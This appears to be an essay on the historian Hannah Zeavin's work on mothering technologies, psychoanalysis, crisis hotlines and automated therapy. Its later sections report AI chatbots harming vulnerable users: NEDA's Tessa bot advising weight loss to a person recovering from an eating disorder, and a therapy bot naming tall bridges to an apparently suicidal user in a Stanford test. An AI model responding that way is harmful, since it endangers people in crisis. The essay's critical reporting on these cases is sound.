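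Parents could also use the same equipment to watch the worker. The nanny cam, which Damage dates to 1992, records the caregiver as well as the child. Zeavin told Byron that people think of the monitor as a tool for care and the nanny cam as a tool for surveillance, but "they're the same technology."

The monitor may have saved mothers some walking, but it also raised the standard for them. A mother who can hear the nursery from the dinner table has less excuse for missing a cry. UnHerd's reviewer describes a vicious cycle in which each device is supposed to make the home safer and purer, the concern with purity makes both mother and device suspect, and the remedy is more mothering and more devices. Zeavin calls the ideal mother in this system "infinitely rechargeable and always on". The Radio Nurse advertisement shows how Zenith hoped to appeal to parents, but it is weaker evidence of how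 families behaved, because it doesn't show how many people wanted the device or what they did with it.

### Hot and cool mothers

The terms "hot" and "cool" in the subtitle come from the media theorist Marshall McLuhan. As The Society Pages explains, a hot medium, such as film or radio, fills one sense with detail and leaves the audience little to do, while a cool medium supplies less detail, so the audience has to work harder. His examples of cool media were the telephone and the fuzzy television of the 1960s.

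Applied to mothers, "hot" describes too much mothering and "cool" too little. The cool mother was the "refrigerator mother", whom experts blamed for her child's autism from the late 1940s. Douglas tells this history in *Refrigerator Mothers*. The hot mother smothered her child. During the Second World War, Edward Strecker told hundreds of medical professionals in lectures that "bad momming" had made men unfit for the draft. These uses fit McLuhan's terms only loosely. He classed television as cool, yet the complaint about it in the 1960s was that it overstimulated children. This weakens Zeavin's argument only slightly, because experts found fault with both hot and cool mothers.

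If a mother could be too hot or too cool, researchers could try to measure the right amount of mothering. René Spitz, a Viennese psychoanalyst, filmed babies in the 1940s and compared those in orphanages with those in middle-class homes. He also worked in an American women's prison, which Zeavin was the first scholar to identify as Bedford, in upstate New York. Bedford has the oldest surviving prison programme for mothers and babies. During the pandemic, Zeavin obtained its confidential log books from state and prison archives.

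Film let researchers like Spitz score a mother's smallest gestures as good or bad and predict from them how the child would turn out. Zeavin sees this as one of the origins of attachment theory, which holds that a child's early bond with a caregiver shapes its later relationships. She calls the theory's logic "if-then": if the mother is absent this much, then the child will suffer that much. She had used the same phrase for automated therapy in *The Distance Cure*.

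Attachment theory could be right even if it began in a prison, and John Bowlby, usually credited as its founder, drew on much besides Spitz's work. Zeavin is more convincing on how people used the theory. By the 1970s it had entered court proceedings, and during the prison boom later in the century, Protean reports, the length of a woman's sentence became tied to the legal definition of a fit mother. Courts that imprisoned a woman for years and then held her absence against her were relying on evidence they had created.

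"Screen parking", the subject of the fifth chapter, means leaving a child in front of a screen so that an adult can do something else. Zeavin starts with early research on whether movies made children delinquent. To measure how restless children were after a film, investigators hooked them up to a device that was, she told Byron, "probably called a jiggleometer". Comic books, television and tablets later caused similar alarm, although mothers had been quieting children with optical toys since the late 1800s. Zeavin gives no advice about screen time, and her history offers no basis for any. We can learn something about the worriers from the similar alarm over cinema, but not whether tablets are bad for children.

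UnHerd's reviewer, a mother who recognised herself in the book, found it "less convincing" when Zeavin blamed the nuclear family. She objected that two-parent households are far older than the twentieth century, and that Zeavin shifts between an ideal of the family and how families really lived. She also wanted to know what motherhood was like before the change and how non-Western societies do it. The question about the past is a little unfair, since the book covers nannies and wet nurses at length, but the gap on other societies is real. She ended up suspecting that technology is the true culprit, which is the habit of thought whose history Zeavin was writing. The Cleveland Review of Books was more admiring, but its reviewer noted that the book keeps Zeavin's own ideas about how else to raise children "relatively close to its chest".

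### All Freud's Children and a poem

The Whiting Foundation, which gave Zeavin a grant in 2024 for her third book, *All Freud's Children: A Story of Inheritance*, describes it as a group biography of psychoanalysts and their children, beginning with Sigmund and Anna Freud. The book grew out of "Composite Case", whose most striking episode concerns Anna.

Freud analysed his own daughter, Anna, which a basic rule of the profession would later forbid. "A Child Is Being Beaten", which he published in 1919, discusses a fantasy that several patients had reported to him, and Zeavin identifies Anna as one of the six cases behind it. Three years later Anna had to present a paper to qualify as an analyst. She had never treated anyone, so she wrote about herself as an anonymous patient and offered the case as an illustration of her father's theory. To her audience it sounded like independent confirmation,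 but Anna had supplied some of the original evidence.

Zeavin doesn't accuse Freud of cruelty, and she lists much worse experiments that other scientists performed on children. She thinks analysts turned to their families for proof, which they badly wanted because outsiders kept calling them quacks. She includes herself in the pattern. When she tells her mother about a game in which her small son wants her to be both predator and rescuer, her mother explains it with Melanie Klein's theory of splitting, in which an infant divides a parent into a good figure and a bad one. Zeavin compares herself to Max Graf, who sent Freud his notes on Little Hans.

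Zeavin's page on *All Freud's Children*, her history of psychoanalysis, lists the book as under contract with Fern Press in Britain and Penguin Press in the United States. Fern Press planned to publish it in spring 2026, according to The Bookseller's *Fern Press signs Zeavin's new history of psychoanalysis All Freud's Children*, but it does not seem to have appeared by late 2026.

She has also gone back to publishing poetry. "Once a poet, always a poet," she told Byron, "even if you try to kill it off." On December 15, 2025, The Yale Review published "A Peer Among Friends", her poem for the poet Alice Notley. It opens with a man who, after a few years, begins talking at a windshield, then moves through a wedding, a car radio that may not exist and a list of dead friends. The line "when absence is what is / present, we can go on" returns to the subject of *The Distance Cure*.

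## From crisis hotlines to chatbots: her criticism of automated care

Zeavin's criticism of therapy chatbots starts from the suicide hotline, an earlier way to get help free, anonymously and without leaving home. Two psychologists and a psychiatrist at the Los Angeles Suicide Prevention Center long got the credit for inventing it. In *Precisely No*, a 2022 podcast episode, Zeavin told Mangan that the credit belongs to Chad Varah, a London vicar who founded the Samaritans in 1953. At the start of his career, Varah had buried a girl who killed herself because she mistook her first period for a sign of venereal disease. Zeavin gives the girl's age as 13, but *The Good Samaritans* (Carlat, 2004) quotes a passage in which Varah wrote that she was 14.

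Varah had urged suicidal parishioners to see psychiatrists, but according to Zeavin, none of them went. They were also unlikely to call the police, because attempting suicide was a crime. So he offered them a stranger on the telephone who would listen without judging, and he soon trained volunteers to take the calls.

Bernard Mayes, a British priest who was secretly gay, brought the idea to San Francisco. He kept the telephone and the volunteers but did not want callers to end up with psychiatrists, who then classed homosexuality as a disorder and sometimes treated it with lobotomy. Zeavin told Mangan that Mayes began in the 1950s, although the usual date is the early 1960s. The Los Angeles center tried to close his hotline because it ran around the clock and relied on amateurs. When that failed, she says, the center copied it.

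In *The Third Choice*, a 2020 essay for Somatosphere, Zeavin describes the hotline as an attempt at care "outside the jurisdiction of psychiatry and policing". Police could still trace a call by following the wire by hand, she told Bender and Hanna, but hotlines refused to allow it. Some services were less firm. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2023) is about a 1965 film in which Sidney Poitier plays a hotline volunteer who rescues a caller. In the article, Zeavin places the early American hotline somewhere between anonymous peer care and state intervention.

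### Tracing callers

Many hotlines now practise what they call "active rescue". If a counsellor believes a caller is in immediate danger, the service asks emergency responders to find the person, and police may turn up at the door. Zeavin says this also happens when someone hangs up or the call drops.

In a 2022 Slate article, Zeavin and Yana Calou of Trans Lifeline, a hotline that refuses to send police, criticised crisis services that send police to callers. Articles about suicide usually end with the number of a large crisis service. Because theirs criticised two of those services, they worked with their editors to list five others for readers who were afraid of a police visit.

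She objects partly to the police visit itself, because some suicidal callers have a gun they mean to use only on themselves, and American police are more likely to use violence against Black people. She also told Mangan that many studies show that police intervention and forced hospitalisation make people more suicidal in the long run. Such studies are hard to interpret because the people police take to hospital were often already at higher risk.

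There is also evidence in favour of hotlines. RAND's *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California* notes that emergency crews may save a caller's life, and that independent listeners have heard callers become less distressed during calls. But RAND found no study showing that hotlines reduce a community's suicide rate. Speaking of Suicide's *Why Do Suicide Hotlines Get So Much Hate?* (2022) disputes the complaint on Twitter that counsellors only suggest a warm bath, put callers on hold or call the police, and argues that a counsellor will probably help. Even so, someone who fears the police can't be sure before dialling that the call won't lead to a police visit.

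Zeavin overstated one technical point. In June 2023 she said that 988, the national crisis number introduced the year before, locates callers "down to their address level". That same month, Route Fifty's *The government has a controversial idea to track mental health crisis calls* (2023) reported that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was still considering whether to allow this. However, crisis centres could already have a call traced by asking 911, as Mad in America (2022) had reported.

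988 later introduced georouting, which uses a rough location to connect a caller with a nearby centre. The privacy group EPIC accepted georouting but asked the FCC to ban geolocation, which can locate the individual caller. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) discusses location tracking alongside police and forced hospitalisation, as Zeavin does.

### Patients as users

When Zeavin spoke to Friedman in 2021, her main worry was therapy apps, most of which still connected patients with human therapists. She disliked companies calling a patient a "user" or, worse, a "consumer". She also said that a company offering "wellness" or "coaching" may do people some good, but it isn't offering therapy and regulators don't treat it as therapy.

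Kleeman (2023), in *Does AI know you better than you know yourself?*, describes, for example, an executive at the chatbot company Wysa who kept saying "patients" and hastily correcting himself, because Wysa had no licence to treat anyone.

Many of these companies sell to employers, often by arguing that depression costs the economy billions of dollars. Zeavin thinks this confuses getting better with getting back to work. She also worried about the therapists, who have to provide the help that apps promise patients at any hour. When therapists can't keep up, both they and their patients suffer. She cited reporting by Kashmir Hill in The New York Times and Molly Fischer in New York magazine but gave no figures of her own. But she spoke well of an app that Rashaad Newsome was developing for Black people dealing with rage and depression after police killings.

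### Koko, Crisis Text Line and Tessa

By June 2023, when Zeavin appeared on Bender and Hanna's podcast, the question had become whether software should help write the replies or write all of them. Koko, an online peer-support service, had tried using software to help write them. Zeavin said Koko had replaced its volunteers with ChatGPT "without telling users".

Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* gives a different account, despite its headline. For a few days in October 2022, Koko let helpers generate drafts with GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, then edit, send or reject them. About 4,000 people took part in exchanges that included 30,000 of these messages. Recipients rated them higher than messages people had written alone, and response times fell by half.

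Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, ended the test because the messages "felt kind of sterile". He then tweeted that the approach stopped working "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine", which sounded as if users had not known. Morris later said that by "people" he meant himself and his team, and that each message carried a note about the bot.

Bender corrected part of Zeavin's account on the podcast, explaining that volunteers had seen the drafts first. But she too thought that only the volunteers had consented. If Morris is right about the notes, both were mistaken about consent. Zeavin argued more convincingly that a person in crisis can't be expected to work out what a bot is doing in the conversation. Koko had not submitted the experiment to an ethics board, and the law did not require it to.

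Zeavin had more sympathy for Crisis Text Line, at least at first. Texting suits teenagers who can't speak without a parent overhearing, and she called the service's work for them "amazing". But she objected to its searching messages for telling combinations of words, saying, "This isn't mental health care, it's matching." The service treated "mg" with "rubber band", for example, as a 99% match for substance abuse.

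In January 2022 Politico reported that Crisis Text Line had shared conversation data with Loris, a for-profit company started by Crisis Text Line's founder, Nancy Lublin. Zeavin told Bender and Hanna that Crisis Text Line "sold the anonymized data" to improve customer service bots for Uber and Lyft.

A board member, danah boyd, denies that Crisis Text Line sold its data. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, boyd (2022) writes that many groups offered to buy the data and that the board's rule was "No selling of data, period." Loris got controlled access to conversations with the identifying details removed. Crisis Text Line held a significant stake in Loris, which it hoped might one day pay for its crisis work.

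"Sold" is therefore wrong if it means that Loris paid for a set of files. But Zeavin's choice of term is understandable, because the charity stood to make money from a company that used its texters' messages. EPIC considered this commercial use unethical however carefully the messages had been anonymized. Zeavin may also have been only half right about the customers. Vice's *Crisis Text Line and the Silicon Valleyfication of Everything* found testimonials from Lyft and Freshly on Loris's website, and does not name Uber as a customer.

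According to Vice, Crisis Text Line promised on its website in 2016 that it "will NEVER share data", and removed the promise a year later. Crisis Text Line ended the agreement within days of Politico's report, after an FCC commissioner asked it to. boyd had voted for Loris because she hoped it would teach more people how to handle a crisis, but she writes that she would not vote for it again.

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) went furthest in automating care. Six paid staff and a couple of supervisors ran its helpline with up to 200 volunteers. The staff, exhausted by the rise in calls during the pandemic, voted to unionise. NEDA then announced that it would close the helpline and promote a chatbot called Tessa.

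Fortune (2023) reported that a helpline worker, Abbie Harper, called this "union busting, plain and simple", and that NEDA denied it, blaming legal liability and growing waiting times. The timing supports Harper, but NEDA's problems were real too, since the staff had wanted a union because they were overworked.

Sharon Maxwell, who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried Tessa in May 2023. It advised her to lose one to two pounds a week and cut 500 to 1,000 calories a day. TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice* reported that NEDA at first blamed "bad actors" and said the arrangement had left "zero opportunity for generative programming". NEDA withdrew the bot on May 30, less than a day after Maxwell sent screenshots.

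The psychologists who designed Tessa had written all its replies in advance. On the podcast, Bender wondered whether someone had since added a large language model. Zeavin said she didn't know but thought so, because the move from bodies to weight to weight loss looked to her like "bad free associative logic". Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), published the day they recorded, confirmed that Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had added a generative feature in 2022. Cass said that NEDA's contract covered the feature, but NEDA said it had never heard of the change.

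Generative AI may not have caused all of Tessa's failures. In October 2022, Tessa had told the head of another eating disorders charity to choose fruit over "unhealthy" snacks. Cass told Michigan Public that the reply was scripted, though one of Tessa's designers denied that her team had written it.

### Her argument about automation

Zeavin sees volunteers and bots as two mid-century ways to "batch process patients" cheaply or for free. NEDA fits this account well because it had both and chose the bot. Crisis Text Line fits less well because it used software to decide which texters needed an answer first, but people wrote the answers. When the board discussed automating some conversations, boyd insisted on "augmentation not automation", and the others agreed.

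She also argues that a bot only appears more private than a hotline. A hotline caller speaks to someone who can't see them, while a person typing to a bot seems to be speaking to nobody and may say anything. Wysa's executive told Kleeman much the same and compared his product to a confessional. But the company running the bot can keep every word, and Zeavin said that this "de-anonymizes" people in desperate need.

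That goes too far as a general rule, because a company can store a conversation without knowing whose it is. Hotlines kept records too, and Zeavin found call logs in a public archive, but nobody was likely to build a product from those logs. boyd concedes that someone might identify a texter even from scrubbed messages, which is why researchers had to sign contracts promising not to try.

Zeavin's most useful criticism is that companies automating mental health care apply data ethics and forget the ethics of psychiatry and psychology, which she calls a "choosing of the lower standard". A company following data ethics checks whether it has removed patients' names and whether its terms of service allow it to use the data. A therapist has to ask whether the patient understood and agreed to that use, and whether it will help them.

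By her own account, boyd worried a good deal about consent. She knew that nobody in crisis reads terms of service, but decided it would be wrong not to use old conversations to train new counsellors. Many clinicians would accept that, since hospitals also teach from past cases, but using the conversations for customer service software is much harder to justify as care. Zeavin values hotlines because they are not psychiatric. She also wants clinical ethics to apply to them, which is consistent because a volunteer can keep a confidence without having the power to diagnose or commit anyone.

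Her last claim is that automation does the most harm to people who can't afford a therapist. Two lines from the podcast are often quoted, but only one is Zeavin's. Her remark that people with less money would get "shunted" to a machine was about a JPMorgan investment bot, while Hanna spoke of chatbots for the poor and "real humans for everybody else". But Zeavin had said earlier, about Crisis Text Line, that people who can't pay for private therapy were most exposed to "capture and control". The philosopher Serife Tekin, whom Kleeman interviewed, also expects a two-tier system, and cites a chatbot that the company behind Tessa made for Syrian refugees in Lebanon.

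### The evidence since 2023

Zeavin seems to have said little about ChatGPT or AI companions from 2024 to 2026. The latest article on AI therapy listed on her website's press page, *Media*, is from The Washington Post in February 2023. Others have since borrowed her vocabulary. Data & Society's *All the Lonely People* uses her term "auto-intimacy", which means relating to oneself through a device, to describe people who confide in chatbots. One of them found a robot easier because "I could talk to it almost nonstop".

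The best evidence for chatbots comes from Therabot, which Dartmouth researchers built for mental health care. VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) calls it the first generative chatbot to show clinical results in a published trial. In that trial, published in 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either to use Therabot for four weeks or to join a waiting list.

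Depression scores fell by about 6 points among Therabot users and by about 2.6 points among people on the waiting list, on a scale that runs to 27. Cheng (2026) notes in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* that the other two groups also improved more with the bot. Staff monitored the conversations and could step in, a safeguard that most people who discuss their troubles with ChatGPT don't have.

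Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list is fair when people would otherwise get no help. Tessa's designers had made the same comparison, but Bender pointed out on the podcast that NEDA's callers already had volunteers to talk to. The Therabot trial likewise supports offering a supervised chatbot to people on a waiting list, but it doesn't justify closing a helpline.

In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025), Jared Moore and colleagues at Stanford tested language models and commercial therapy bots for dangerous replies by sending them messages that suggested delusions, suicidal thoughts or other serious symptoms. In one, a person who had just lost a job asked about tall bridges, and a therapy bot supplied the information. Human therapists answered the same messages appropriately 93% of the time, more often than any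 bot. AI companies have since replaced the models in that study, so its failure rates don't apply to the models of late 2026. A therapy bot may run on an older or cheaper model than the best available, and its users usually can't tell.

Cost explains only some of the demand for AI therapy. WBHM's *With therapy hard to get, people lean on AI for mental health* describes a mother whose sessions went from $30 to $275 each when her therapist stopped taking insurance. She turned to ChatGPT for $20 a month and liked being able to use it after a nightmare. But Scientific American reported on a survey of more than 1,200 psychologists in which 35% had patients using AI as an extra therapist, so some people who can see a professional also want AI.

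Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29 and had a therapist, was one of them. She told only ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts before her death, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). It is impossible to know from one case whether she would have told a person if the chatbot had not existed. Her death is also a difficult case for Zeavin's position on rescue. Zeavin wants hotlines not to send the police, and a chatbot that alerts nobody never will, but many readers will wish that ChatGPT had alerted someone. Zeavin would presumably answer that a trained volunteer can stay with a caller and try to persuade them to get help, without calling the police.

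The case for using chatbots to widen access rests on the shortage of care. Tom Insel, a former head of the National Institute of Mental Health, told KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist* that most people who need care don't get it. OpenAI engineers had told him that 5% to 10% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million users relied on it for mental health support, which would be 40 to 80 million people.

Zeavin accepts that the need is real, but she suspects that the word "access" is used to cover for worse care. She told Friedman that teletherapy had almost always been free or cheap before the pandemic, and that communities had often organised it for themselves. In her view, people without a therapist should get free help from a human being, as Varah's callers did. Jess McAllen adds in an essay that people who fall through the gaps tend to have the most complicated problems, which chatbots handle worst.

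This is a good answer to anyone who wants to replace a working helpline, but it is less helpful to someone who can't get through to one at three in the morning. NEDA could not keep up with its callers even with 200 volunteers. MindSite News' *988 Crisis Line Rolls out Georouting Technology* reported that 988 had answered more than 10 million calls, texts and chats about two years after it started. That is far fewer than the number of people Insel thinks use ChatGPT this way. 988 is the closest thing the United States has to the free human service Zeavin wants, but she tells people who fear the police to think carefully before they call it.
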